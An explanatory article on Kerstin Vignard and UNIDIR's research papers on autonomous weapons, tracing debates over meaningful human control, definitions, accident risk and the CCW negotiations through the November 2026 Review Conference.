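# Kerstin Vignard on autonomous weapons diplomacy and AI in international security

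## Vignard's career, UNIDIR and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Kerstin Vignard is a specialist in disarmament and new technology who was deputy director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) when governments began to discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. An autonomous weapon is, roughly, one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once activated. From 2013 Vignard led UNIDIR's research on these weapons. The institute wrote its papers for the diplomats in the talks, many of whom had no scientific background. Through that work she influenced which questions the delegates considered and which terms they could use when they disagreed.

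As a master's student at Syracuse University's Maxwell School, Vignard was thinking of a career in public health until a placement in Geneva let her watch diplomats negotiate the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. In the Maxwell School's profile *What's in a Name?* (2018), she recalled the skill of the negotiators and "how much personalities really matter". She graduated in 1996 and found a job at UNIDIR through networking. According to The Org, an online staff directory, she started there in 1997, ran its projects and publications, edited its journal *Disarmament Forum*, and served as deputy director from March 2012 to July 2021. In October 2021 she joined the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in the United States. The directory is not an official biography and its months may be slightly off, but its outline fits other documents. The Maxwell School called her deputy director in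 2018, and the programme of UNIDIR's *Cyber Stability Conference* (2020) lists her as a speaker for the institute.

UNIDIR is an autonomous UN institute in Geneva. Since 1980 it has worked with diplomats, officials and researchers to help governments think through questions of security and arms control. Governments and foundations fund it through voluntary contributions. It does not speak for the UN, and each of its papers on autonomous weapons carries a note that the views in it are not necessarily those of the UN or of the sponsors.

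### The convention and the talks

States have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon. UN documents usually use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) adopted much the same working definition as the one above, but noted that it might exclude software that picks or recommends targets before launch. Older weapons also complicate the definition. The Phalanx, a shipboard gun that the US Navy has used since 1980, can destroy incoming missiles without any further human decision once the crew has switched it on. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), a primer on definitions, noted that the Geneva debate has not been about such weapons. It reasonably asked what exactly the new worry is if these weapons already work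 without a human decision in real time.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty for banning or restricting weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. States add protocols to its short main text to address new weapons. One protocol banned blinding lasers before anyone had fully developed them, so some states were unpersuaded in 2017 by the argument that a ban on autonomous weapons would be premature.

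The CCW's consensus rule also mattered to the governments that chose the convention. It lets one objecting state block a mandate or a decision, whereas the UN General Assembly decides by majority. Angela Kane, a former UN disarmament chief, explained in the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) that states opposing a treaty will also oppose moving the subject to the Assembly, because they would lose their veto there.

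The debate over autonomous weapons reached the CCW through human rights work. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, recommended a moratorium on what he called lethal autonomous robots. France, which chaired the CCW, then proposed an informal meeting of experts. It took place on 13–16 May 2014 and was the first multilateral meeting on the topic, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2014). The mandate covered only discussion, and few delegations arrived with a national policy.

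Two more informal meetings followed, in April 2015 with 90 states and in April 2016 with 94. By the 2016 meeting, 14 states wanted a pre-emptive ban, while the United States and Israel pointed to possible benefits such as greater precision. The delegates still agreed to recommend a more formal body, and in late 2016 the CCW set up a group of governmental experts, a UN format in which experts named by states try to agree on a report. The group was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations" and to consider a working definition. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, Vignard (2017) contrasted the CCW's discussions, which outside experts and campaigners could attend, with the UN's groups of governmental experts on cyber security, in which 15 to 25 states met in private.

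Members had not paid their dues, so the CCW cancelled the first of the new group's two planned weeks of meetings in 2017, and the group did not meet until November. Its Indian chair, Amandeep Singh Gill, wanted a better understanding of the problem before anyone examined solutions. The group concluded that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, continues to apply to these weapons and that states remain responsible for deploying them. By then 21 states were calling for a ban, and Israel, Russia, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed one.

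### How the paper series worked

UNIDIR had started its own project, "The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies", in 2013, before the first CCW meeting. It planned the project for 18 months and then extended it. UNIDIR aimed to give policymakers ideas and distinctions they could use to reach their own policies, and from the outset it declined to recommend one.

Donor governments paid for the project on top of UNIDIR's core funding. UNIDIR invited small groups of experts from different fields to meetings, drew on their discussions for short papers, and published the papers on its website. It also held events for delegates. The Netherlands and Switzerland funded the first paper. Eleven people met for three days in March 2014, among them Heyns, the computer scientist Kristian Hammond, Richard Moyes of the British organisation Article 36, and Vignard. UNIDIR published the resulting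 paper, *Framing Discussions on the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), in May, the month the CCW talks opened. That month it also convened a second meeting, which Vignard attended, for its paper on human control, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014).

UNIDIR's diplomatic work included a lunchtime panel for delegates on 11 April 2016 at the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters. In the invitation, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), the institute argued that delegates had mostly discussed the legal and ethical risks of weapons that work as intended, and it wanted them to consider weapons that do not. John Borrie of UNIDIR spoke on unintentional risk, Heather Roff on new combinations of technologies, Paul Scharre on strategic stability and Wendell Wallach on ways forward. In his slides, *Unintentional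 risks* (2016), Borrie asked whether anyone had mapped these risks systematically and whether they deserved serious attention from policymakers. All four speakers also attended an expert meeting that UNIDIR convened that month, as did Vignard, whom the invitation does not list as a panellist. The paper on accidents that followed cites articles from July 2016, so it came out about three months after the panel at the earliest.

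UNIDIR lists the series of papers among its publications. Several share the project's title and differ only in their subtitles, so the table below lists them by subject.

| No. | Year | Subject | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2014 | Framing the debate | What should states consider before they choose a policy? |
| 2 | 2014 | Meaningful human control | Can this idea organise the talks, or even become a norm? |
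| 3 | 2015 | Ethics and social values | How do values bear on a debate about law and technology? |
| 4 | 2015 | The sea | What is different in the setting where experts expected such weapons first? |
| 5 | 2016 | Accidents | How might these weapons fail and harm people nobody meant to harm? |
| 6 | 2017 | Definitions | Which concerns does each proposed definition capture or leave out? |
| 7 | 2017 | Cyber operations | What happens when autonomous weapons and cyber operations interact? |
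| 8 | 2018 | Artificial intelligence | What can current AI do, and where does it fail? |

UNIDIR also published a primer on algorithmic bias in 2018. By 2021 it had produced 15 studies on autonomous weapons, according to *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021). It was still contributing to the debate in June 2026, when it published a compendium of scenarios for analysing such weapons.

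Canada, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands and Switzerland had all contributed to the project by the time of UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015), and no other government appears as a project donor in the papers up to 2018. Germany chaired the informal meetings of 2015 and 2016 and also paid for the 2017 primer on definitions. Nothing suggests that donors dictated findings, but the range of voices was narrow. The primer compares working definitions from the Red Cross and five governments: France, the Netherlands, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. It includes none from China, Russia or any country in Africa, Asia or Latin America, partly because not every state had offered one. In 2016, China and Russia had mostly reacted to other states' positions. UNIDIR had already warned in 2014 that most knowledge of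 military interest in autonomy came from a few countries, and that someone needed to ask the developing world.

UNIDIR's work may have influenced the talks. The institute had brought experts together on cyber attacks against autonomous weapons in November 2015 and had raised the matter in its annual statements to the CCW. In September 2017, as UNIDIR itself pointed out, the chair of the expert group asked in a paper for delegates whether such weapons would be open to hacking. However, hacking is an obvious enough worry that the chair could have thought of it without UNIDIR's help.

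### What UNIDIR meant by autonomy

UNIDIR chose the word "technologies" for the project's title because it wanted the broadest category available. By the second paper, the term covered machines, systems of machines, and the knowledge people use to design, organise and operate them. A narrower word such as "robots" would have excluded things such as the "at rest" systems that the 2017 primer describes, which are software that selects possible targets or helps to calculate whether an attack would cause disproportionate harm. This software has no direct connection to a munition, but it can shape a decision to use force.

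In the 2014 framing paper, UNIDIR described autonomy as a spectrum running from remotely controlled machines such as drones, through automated systems, to fully autonomous ones. The institute warned against relying on this spectrum, because a machine's place on it is of little use to a delegate who doesn't know which of the machine's functions are autonomous. A weapon may navigate by itself, for example, while a person chooses the target. Most people accept autonomous navigation, but some worry about autonomous target selection, and many more worry about an autonomous decision to fire.

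UNIDIR therefore proposed that states look at functions together with the conditions that make them more or less acceptable. It listed seven variables:

- whether the system sets its own goals and plans, or needs approval for them;
- how predictable its actions are;
- how often and how precisely people communicate with it;
- how deeply it can reason;
- how good its sensors are, and how well it combines what they detect;
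- what limits people place on its location and surroundings;
- which functions it can carry out, such as navigation or weapons release.

The Phalanx illustrates the method. It has great freedom to fire, but it defends a ship, aims at objects, and operates where there is little else to hit. The same freedom would be much more troubling in a city full of civilians. The institute suggested that states postpone a definition until they had identified the functions that troubled them, because a premature definition based on technical features would be easy to evade as the technology changed. It also asked whether we would want a weapon to do something if it could, a question that does not depend on forecasts.

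The drawback of this approach is that a long study of variables suits states that want no treaty, while states that want one need to know what it would cover. UNIDIR believed that the discussion lacked focus, with people treating objects, characteristics and uses as if they were the same thing. That was true, but clearer language can settle only disagreements that come from confusion. By November 2017 five governments openly opposed a ban, and under a consensus rule any one of them could block it, however well everyone understood the terms.

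When the expert group's mandate called for work on a definition, UNIDIR set out three ways to build one in its 2017 primer. States could start from the weapon's technical features, the human's role, or the tasks the weapon carries out alone. UNIDIR favoured no single approach. Delegates might first decide which roles people must keep, then find the tasks in which autonomy threatens those roles, and only then name the technical features they want or fear.

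UNIDIR's 2018 primer on AI for delegates, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, distinguishes autonomy from intelligence. Intelligence is a system's ability to work out the best course of action toward its goals in a wide range of environments. Autonomy is its freedom in pursuing those goals, which increases as it takes on more tasks or operates with less supervision, for longer periods, or in more complex surroundings. A chess grandmaster with tied hands may know the winning move but be unable to make it. The distinction matters for policy because people choose whether to give a machine autonomy; it does not gain autonomy just by becoming more intelligent.

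The 2018 definition does not fit perfectly with UNIDIR's 2017 account, which treated a landmine as merely automated because it follows a fixed rule and decides nothing. A landmine also lies unsupervised for years, which the 2018 definition counts as a kind of freedom, so by that definition it has rather a lot of autonomy.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, made a sharper complaint in *Unpriming the pump* (2018). She objected to UNIDIR's step from claiming that more intelligent systems could receive more autonomy to claiming that they would then accomplish their goals. The primer's leading examples were games such as Go, in which a programmer can state the goal exactly and a computer can simulate millions of matches, but goals in war can't be stated that exactly. Suchman also thought that the primer made too much of rapid progress in AI, though developments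 since then have favoured UNIDIR's view. Her first objection still holds, because a system that is excellent at reaching a stated goal is dangerous if nobody can state the right one.

### Who wrote the papers

Suchman also noticed that the primer had no named author. Its acknowledgements included Scharre, who worked at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and she inferred that the think tank's views were well represented. An acknowledgement is weak evidence for that, but readers of an unsigned paper can only guess whose judgement they are relying on.

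In most of the series, UNIDIR took sole responsibility for the views expressed and thanked its experts by name. It made clear in the accidents paper that this did not imply their endorsement. On its website, the institute credits the framing paper to its Security and Technology Programme. The 2017 cyber operations paper differs in that its acknowledgements state that Vignard drafted it. For the other papers, she is documented as project leader and as a participant in the meetings of March 2014, May 2014, November 2015 and April 2016. Project leaders usually shape their projects' papers, but her role does not show who wrote a given argument or who first thought of it.

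Her own statements show that she shared the central idea. She told the Maxwell School in 2018 that autonomy can apply to nearly any function of a weapon, from navigation to target selection, and that the question is which functions should stay under human control. UNIDIR had made the same argument in the framing paper four years earlier. She also found neither "killer robots" nor "fully autonomous weapon systems" a particularly helpful term. By 2021 UNIDIR was handling authorship differently, at least in its survey of its own work on autonomous weapons. Spazian and colleagues signed the survey, and a note in it made the individual authors responsible for its views.

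## Meaningful human control over weapons

When the CCW talks opened in May 2014, many delegates welcomed "meaningful human control" as a basis for discussion. The British organisation Article 36 had coined the phrase in a commentary on the UK defence ministry's 2011 doctrine for unmanned systems, and had developed it in briefing papers for CCW delegates. The term "human control" was older. In 2010 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control convened a group of experts in Berlin, who warned of the loss of human control. In 2012 the US Defense Department used the term to define semi-autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted people to control a weapon's "critical functions", meaning acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. By adding the word "meaningful", Article 36 raised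 the question of how good the control has to be.

UNIDIR's expert meeting that month had fifteen named participants, including Vignard and Richard Moyes. Moyes belonged to Article 36, the organisation behind the phrase "meaningful human control", so he was helping UNIDIR assess his own organisation's phrase. In the resulting paper, UNIDIR was sympathetic to the idea but left many questions open.

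### What people are supposed to control

Article 36 called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. Other speakers soon dropped "over individual attacks", and UNIDIR noticed that they could then mean control over the weapon, its critical functions, or each attack. UNIDIR thought any of these readings could be valid, as long as speakers made clear which one they meant.

The same weapon can meet or fail the requirement depending on whether people must control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. Suppose an army launches a munition that circles over a region and dives into any enemy radar it detects. If people need only control the weapon, the army can point out that its engineers tested the munition and its officers chose where to send it. If people must control the critical functions, the army does not meet the requirement, because the munition selects the radar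 by itself. If they must control each attack, the answer depends on whether the launch counts as the attack or only the dive does, and on how much the commander knew about what the munition would find.

The words "meaningful" and "control" are just as open to interpretation. "Meaningful" could refer to whether a person has enough time to intervene, use judgment or call off an attack. For some people, "control" requires an operator who watches the system and makes every critical decision. Others think good design is enough if the weapon works reliably and predictably, even when nobody approves the individual attack. Under this second view, meaningful human control permits weapons that most people think it rules out.

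UNIDIR also pointed out that control in the military sense covers several steps: gathering intelligence, identifying a target, judging whether the attack will be discriminate and proportionate, and deciding to attack. It asked whether human control was equally necessary at each step, and how anyone could exercise it when an enemy jams communications or when two advanced armies fight faster than people can follow. Autonomy is most attractive to armed forces in these conditions, so a norm that did not hold in them would do little to restrain its use.

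### Why UNIDIR did not insist on a definition

With so much unsettled, UNIDIR presented meaningful human control as an approach to discussion, not as a solution to the legal, technical or moral questions. UNIDIR saw several advantages in the idea. Diplomats could use the phrase without technical training, and could focus on a goal they might share, keeping some form of control over all weapons, instead of guessing about future technology. The idea also fitted international humanitarian law, which assigns responsibility for decisions to people, and left room for ethics, which people tend to neglect in purely legal or technical debates.

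UNIDIR doubted that "meaningful human control" needed a precise definition. Humanitarian law already relies on terms that its treaties do not define, such as "unnecessary suffering" and "indiscriminate effects". The United Kingdom and the United States had also stated policies that required human control or human judgment, so parts of the idea already had some acceptance.

The comparison with existing law is only partly reassuring. Treaties already forbid weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, so governments have to apply that phrase to real weapons and defend their interpretation. But no treaty requires meaningful human control, so a government can accept the phrase, leave it vague, and give up nothing.

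### The eight parameters

UNIDIR offered eight parameters that affect how much control people have over a weapon, and raised doubts about most of them itself.

For meaningful human control, an operator and a commander first need to understand what the weapon does and what else is near the target. Once a weapon performs the critical functions, it also takes over assessing its surroundings, and it becomes less clear who is accountable for effects the commander did not intend.

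Limits on where and for how long a weapon may operate are the most familiar tools. The Hague Convention of 1907 restricts how long unanchored sea mines may stay active, and a CCW protocol does the same for anti-personnel mines delivered from a distance. An autonomous weapon might similarly have to return to direct human control after a set period. But armies have long used weapons designed for one setting in another, and a crew could simply reactivate a system whenever its period ran out. Nobody could easily check whether a weapon beyond communication range had stopped.

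UNIDIR regarded predictability as a condition of control and distinguished predictable actions from predictable outcomes. A weapon may do what its programmer expects and still surprise the commander, because something in its surroundings changes the result.

States might also allow more autonomy against equipment than against people, and a stationary system that defends a site seems more acceptable than one that moves around searching for targets. UNIDIR was cautious about both distinctions. Weapons meant for equipment can do severe harm to civilians in a city, and a stationary weapon still has to distinguish civilians from combatants.

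The last two parameters concern rules more than machines. Armies expect soldiers to comply with humanitarian law every time, and soldiers who break it may face punishment. No machine is free of error, so states would have to decide whether to deploy a weapon they know will sometimes break the law. There is also no obvious way to punish a weapon. Verification would require states to report on their practice, and UNIDIR suggested starting with the reporting they already do for other weapons.

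UNIDIR mentioned Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, and Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that searches a wide area for radars and dives into them, but did not rate either weapon. The table applies UNIDIR's parameters to both.

| Parameter | Iron Dome | Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of function | The crew knows what it shoots at and what it protects | The crew knows it homes in on radars, but not which one it will find |
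| Space | Airspace around a defended area | A wide search area |
| Time | Each interception is over quickly, though the system may stay on for long periods | The search can last for hours |
| Predictability | Few other objects behave like an incoming rocket, but debris may fall anywhere below | Depends on which radars are switched on and what is next to them |
| Type of target | Objects | Objects, often with people nearby |
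| Mobility | Stationary when in use | Mobile, and searches for targets |
| Standard of compliance | An error usually wastes an interceptor or lets a rocket through | An error can mean an unlawful strike |
| Verification | The site is visible, but the degree of human oversight is not | Outsiders can hardly tell what it detected or why it struck |

Both weapons aim at objects, so a rule that only banned targeting people would allow both. Harpy looks worse because it combines a wide area, a long search and uncertain surroundings. But UNIDIR did not explain how to weigh one parameter against another, or how much uncertainty is too much, so two delegates could agree on every cell of the table and still disagree about Harpy.

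### Rival ways to frame the debate

Delegates had suggested other organising ideas at the May 2014 meeting, and UNIDIR examined two of them at the end of its paper.

One framing was to ask only whether a weapon would predictably comply with humanitarian law. States already accept that law, and engineers could, at least in theory, measure compliance before deployment and compare it with that of human soldiers. UNIDIR doubted that test results would hold on the battlefield. It also expected compliance to fall as more states and groups copied or modified the best systems. A machine would need data to stand in for legal judgments, and UNIDIR asked whether anyone would accept an algorithm that classed all males between 15 and 45 as combatants. This framing also assumes that existing law covers every relevant ethical concern, which is disputed.

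The alternative was human intent, the principle that no machine should take a life unless a person intended that result. The principle expresses a widespread moral feeling and connects with human dignity, but it is hard to apply because the relevant intent could belong to the designer, the programmer, the manufacturer, the commander or the operator. A state might even argue that writing the program expressed intent.

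UNIDIR concluded that meaningful human control was broad enough to include both predictability and intent, so supporters of each had common ground. That breadth is useful at the start of a negotiation but becomes a problem later, because a delegate who wants a person to approve every strike and one who is content with thorough testing can both claim to support the same principle.

### Objections to the idea

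Paul Scharre, who later spoke on UNIDIR's 2016 panel, observed that many existing and uncontroversial weapons would fail one set of minimum standards for meaningful control proposed at the May 2014 meeting. This is a serious problem for any standard requiring close human involvement in every shot. One reply, based on UNIDIR's parameters, is that limits on task and surroundings, like those on Phalanx, can make up for the lack of a person approving each shot. The institute thought it worth studying why such systems had caused so little concern. But a standard loose enough to admit all accepted weapons may also admit Harpy, since some armed forces already have it. Scharre also thought it worth asking why so few countries had bought such weapons when the technology was fairly accessible. Other countries may have wanted to keep control for their own reasons, or may have had no use for the weapons.

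The United States preferred "judgment" to "control". Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let a weapon's commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". UNIDIR considered "judgment" more passive than "control". A commander can exercise judgment by choosing a weapon, a place and a time, and then let the weapon select its targets. The American wording usefully describes how armed forces use systems such as Phalanx, but it is no more precise, because "appropriate" is as vague as "meaningful" and the directive lets the US military decide what is appropriate.

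The phrase is also a political device, as is "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots argued that autonomous weapons should be banned partly because nobody could establish meaningful human control over them. On that view, requiring such control leads quickly to a ban. UNIDIR acknowledged the politics. It defined a framing as a deliberate effort to create shared understandings that motivate collective action, and it expected any new norm to come from a mainly social and political process. But endorsing human control did not commit a state to supporting a ban. By 2026 Russia was endorsing it in Geneva while opposing any new restriction on the weapons.

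In 2020 and 2021, UNIDIR ran table-top exercises on the human role with 198 experts from 75 countries, a much larger group than it had consulted in 2014. The participants talked through invented situations.

### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

From 2024 the expert group on autonomous weapons worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised during the talks. The group's mandate was to agree on elements of an instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. The draft used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combined the American term, "judgement", with Article 36's term, "control". The November 2024 version would have had states ban systems that operated without it, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Delegates were still debating what the phrase meant in September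 2025, when 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, as the disarmament monitor Reaching Critical Will (2025) reported.

The expert group's *Rolling text* (2025) of 18 December was milder. Human judgement and control was now "needed" to ensure that the use and effects of the weapons complied with the law, and states "should" ensure it through five measures:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations with due regard for ethics;
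- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects;
- a bar on significant changes to the mission by the system itself without human intervention;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself;
- a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects.

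Several of these limits match UNIDIR's parameters of 2014, though military planners would have thought of limits on area and time anyway. UNIDIR had left open whether a machine that chooses its own targets could be under human control, and under the draft it could. The draft described an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and engages a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks, and set conditions for using such weapons lawfully. Human control in this sense now meant that people set limits beforehand and could foresee the effects.

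The ICRC considered the next draft, from July 2026, a good enough basis for negotiating a treaty. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it asked states to keep the detailed measures on control and the requirement that the weapons be predictable and reliable. It also wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to limit targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The chair had dropped that limit from earlier versions. Even the ICRC's stricter text would not have ruled out Harpy by its type of target, because it allowed attacks on military radars.

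### The last day of the expert group

The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, after US and Russian diplomats had rewritten much of it. Yu (2026), relaying a Washington Post investigation in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, reported that they worked on the text during the final 15 hours and removed the words "predictable and reliable". Drawing on the same investigation, Tan Jingjing (2026) of the Chinese news agency Xinhua added that the two countries also removed clauses on ethical considerations and on human review of targets identified by AI systems. Each country brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. *Maschine am Abzug* (Rohrbach, 2026), a guest article on a German website, also listed an explicit reference to human rights among the deletions.

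These were substantial losses. UNIDIR had argued in 2014 that a weapon is under control only if it behaves predictably, and human review of targets is among the most concrete forms of human control. The group did keep a requirement of control and specify how people exercise it, as In den Bosch told states at a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He called the agreed elements "a monumental result". Austria's delegate regretted the last-minute deletions at the same meeting but still wanted to negotiate from what remained, as did Human Rights Watch in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

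The central phrase had also changed, to "control and human judgment". "Human" had clearly applied to both nouns in the old order, but a reader could now take "control" to include control by a machine. Greece preferred the earlier wording, according to a United Nations transcript, but accepted the change because the text made clear that people exercise the control. Just before adoption, Turkey's delegate put on record, according to another United Nations transcript, that he understood the phrase to create no new legal standard and to require no constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that states should decide for themselves what forms control takes. UNIDIR's hope that an undefined term could still guide conduct looks weaker after these statements, since governments used the vagueness to keep their existing freedom.

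The American policy was also under revision. The Biden administration had reissued Directive 3000.09 in 2023, with provisions on human judgment similar to some that the diplomats cut in Geneva. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, and Tan reported that the government had published no new version by late September.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, had to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that states start negotiating rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for doing so.

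Stanciuc (2026) writes in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. European Union diplomats also counted the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel among the states that resisted binding rules. Because decisions required consensus, supporters of a treaty had to bargain with its opponents over each word.

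Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traced how the wording changed. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty, but news reports agree on the outcome. A clear majority first backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. During the last night, the "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still provided for states to negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected that phrase and the word "negotiate", and by half past three both were gone.

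The states announced their agreement at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. They will "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, with an expert group reporting in 2028, but they did not commit to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but acknowledged that Guterres had hoped for a binding deal that year. A Brazilian diplomat explained that supporters of a treaty had softened their position in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. The compromise keeps the subject in the CCW, so opponents can still block a binding protocol in 2028.

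## Accidents and unintended harm from autonomous weapons

Most proposals for human control assume that the weapon works properly. UNIDIR's 2016 paper on safety examined what happens when it doesn't, which was also the subject of the institute's April panel for delegates. UNIDIR complained that the Geneva talks had revolved around a "responsibility gap", the problem of who answers for an unlawful attack when a machine picked the target. It thought this problem important but too narrow a focus. A weapon may also harm people in ways that nobody intended or foresaw, and knowing whom to blame afterwards does little to prevent that. Such harm can also occur outside armed conflict, where international humanitarian law does not apply.

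UNIDIR distinguished failures from accidents. A weapon fails when it does not perform as its designers intended, whether because of a coding error, enemy jamming or a situation that nobody anticipated. It can fail while still operating, for example by firing accurately at the wrong vehicles. An accident is a failure that harms people nobody meant to harm, or does harm at an unintended time or place. A drone that loses power and drops into the sea has failed, but if it lands on a fishing boat and injures the crew, the failure is also an accident.

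### Why UNIDIR expected accidents

UNIDIR's first observation was that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. It took the idea from the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose 1984 book *Normal Accidents* gave the theory its name. In a complex system, many parts share connections, so operators can't easily tell which part has gone wrong. Tight coupling means parts affect one another directly, with no slack to catch an error. Together these properties let a trivial fault spread before anyone understands it. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators disbelieved some instruments because the readings did not fit their idea of how the plant worked.

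The rival school, high reliability theory, is more hopeful. Its supporters point to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which have fewer accidents than their dangers would suggest, and credit good organisation, constant training and a preoccupation with what might go wrong. Perrow's followers reply that people cannot train for accidents nobody has imagined, and that organisations learn badly from accidents because people hide their mistakes. They also argue that such systems have contradictory needs, because complexity calls for decisions by people on the spot while tight coupling calls for central control.

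UNIDIR leaned towards the pessimists, partly because armed forces always have goals besides safety. A commander may prefer radio silence to a link that would let an operator shut down a misbehaving weapon. Commanders also don't want their weapons to be so predictable that an enemy could exploit it. A "culture of reliability" among the crew may not help much when the weapon operates far from them.

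The argument is good, but the evidence is weaker than UNIDIR's confident wording suggests. UNIDIR cited Chernobyl, the two lost space shuttles and the Deepwater Horizon oil rig as disasters that happened despite careful design. But Chernobyl's reactor had serious design flaws, and engineers had warned about the shuttle Challenger's seals before its last launch, so a high reliability theorist could blame bad management for both. A list of disasters also doesn't show how often accidents happen. "Inevitable" could mean every month or once a century, and a government needs to know which when deciding whether to buy a weapon.

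### Backups, including human ones

Engineers add backups so that one broken part does not bring down a whole system. UNIDIR argued that backups can also cause accidents, because the extra parts interact in ways nobody planned and because people take more risks when they feel protected.

UNIDIR gave no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose a weapon has two independent devices to stop it from attacking a forbidden target, and each fails once in 1,000 uses. Both will fail together once in a million uses (1,000 × 1,000). But if both rely on the same map, and an error in the map disables both once in 10,000 uses, then a million uses will produce about 100 joint failures from the map and one from coincidence. Joint failure is then about a hundred times more likely than the designer calculated.

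Even so, the pair is about ten times safer than a single device, which would fail 1,000 times in a million uses. The shared cause makes the backup less useful than it looks, and the backup becomes harmful if commanders trust the one-in-a-million figure. If they then order ten times as many attacks as they would have risked with one device, they lose the whole benefit.

A person can also serve as a backup for an autonomous system. Many experts favoured human–machine teams, in which the two share a task, because people are good at noticing context. UNIDIR doubted that such teams alone would prevent accidents. A person and a machine seldom fail independently, because the operator usually sees the target through the weapon's sensors, and one misleading image can cause both to err.

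Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it, makes this worse. Researchers have found it in fields from aviation to medicine, and time pressure can strengthen it. UNIDIR also warned of a "substitution myth", the belief that a machine simply takes over a person's work. An autopilot changes the pilot's job from flying to watching, and the pilot then has to step in at the worst moment with a poor idea of what the machine is doing. Aircraft have crashed this way even though the autopilot worked correctly. UNIDIR added that holding operators responsible for a weapon they cannot understand makes them scapegoats.

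Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, had more confidence in human control as a safeguard. He distinguished three kinds of weapons: those that wait for a person's approval before each attack, those that continue unless a supervisor intervenes, and those that nobody can stop in time. The important difference is how much damage a failing weapon can do before someone corrects it. If a weapon attacks every ten seconds and begins to misidentify its targets, a supervisor who needs a minute to notice and react will stop it after about six wrongful attacks. Without a supervisor, it may continue until it runs out of ammunition. If it has to wait for approval, an alert operator can refuse the first attack.

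UNIDIR's aviation examples mostly concern supervision, where a distracted person lets the machine carry on. They are less relevant to weapons that need approval, which do nothing when the operator is distracted. Automation bias is a problem for both kinds of control, because an operator can approve a bad target as easily as overlook one. Scharre and UNIDIR disagree less than it seems, since Scharre also thought that accidents in complex systems could never be eliminated, and UNIDIR did not claim that human–machine teams were useless.

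### Machine learning and the misfiled tank

UNIDIR expected armed forces to want weapons that use machine learning, in which a system derives its own rules from examples. Machine learning makes hidden interactions harder to find, because even the people who run a large neural network do not fully understand what it has learned, whereas a programmer can read the rules in an ordinary program. In 2016 UNIDIR wrote that nobody could produce formal proofs of how such systems behave, and that interpretability, the study of what they have learned, was at an early stage. By then Google had driven its autonomous cars more than two million kilometres and still wanted more tests. UNIDIR found it hard to imagine equivalent testing for weapons.

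The claims about proofs and interpretability are now out of date. Since 2017 engineers have proved specific properties of small networks, including some that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. By 2025 researchers could trace some of the steps a large language model takes to reach an answer. But a proof needs an exact statement of what the network should do, and nobody can state exactly what every ambulance looks like to a camera through smoke. UNIDIR's worry still applies to weapons that have to recognise things in a city, though less to weapons whose tasks are simple enough to specify precisely.

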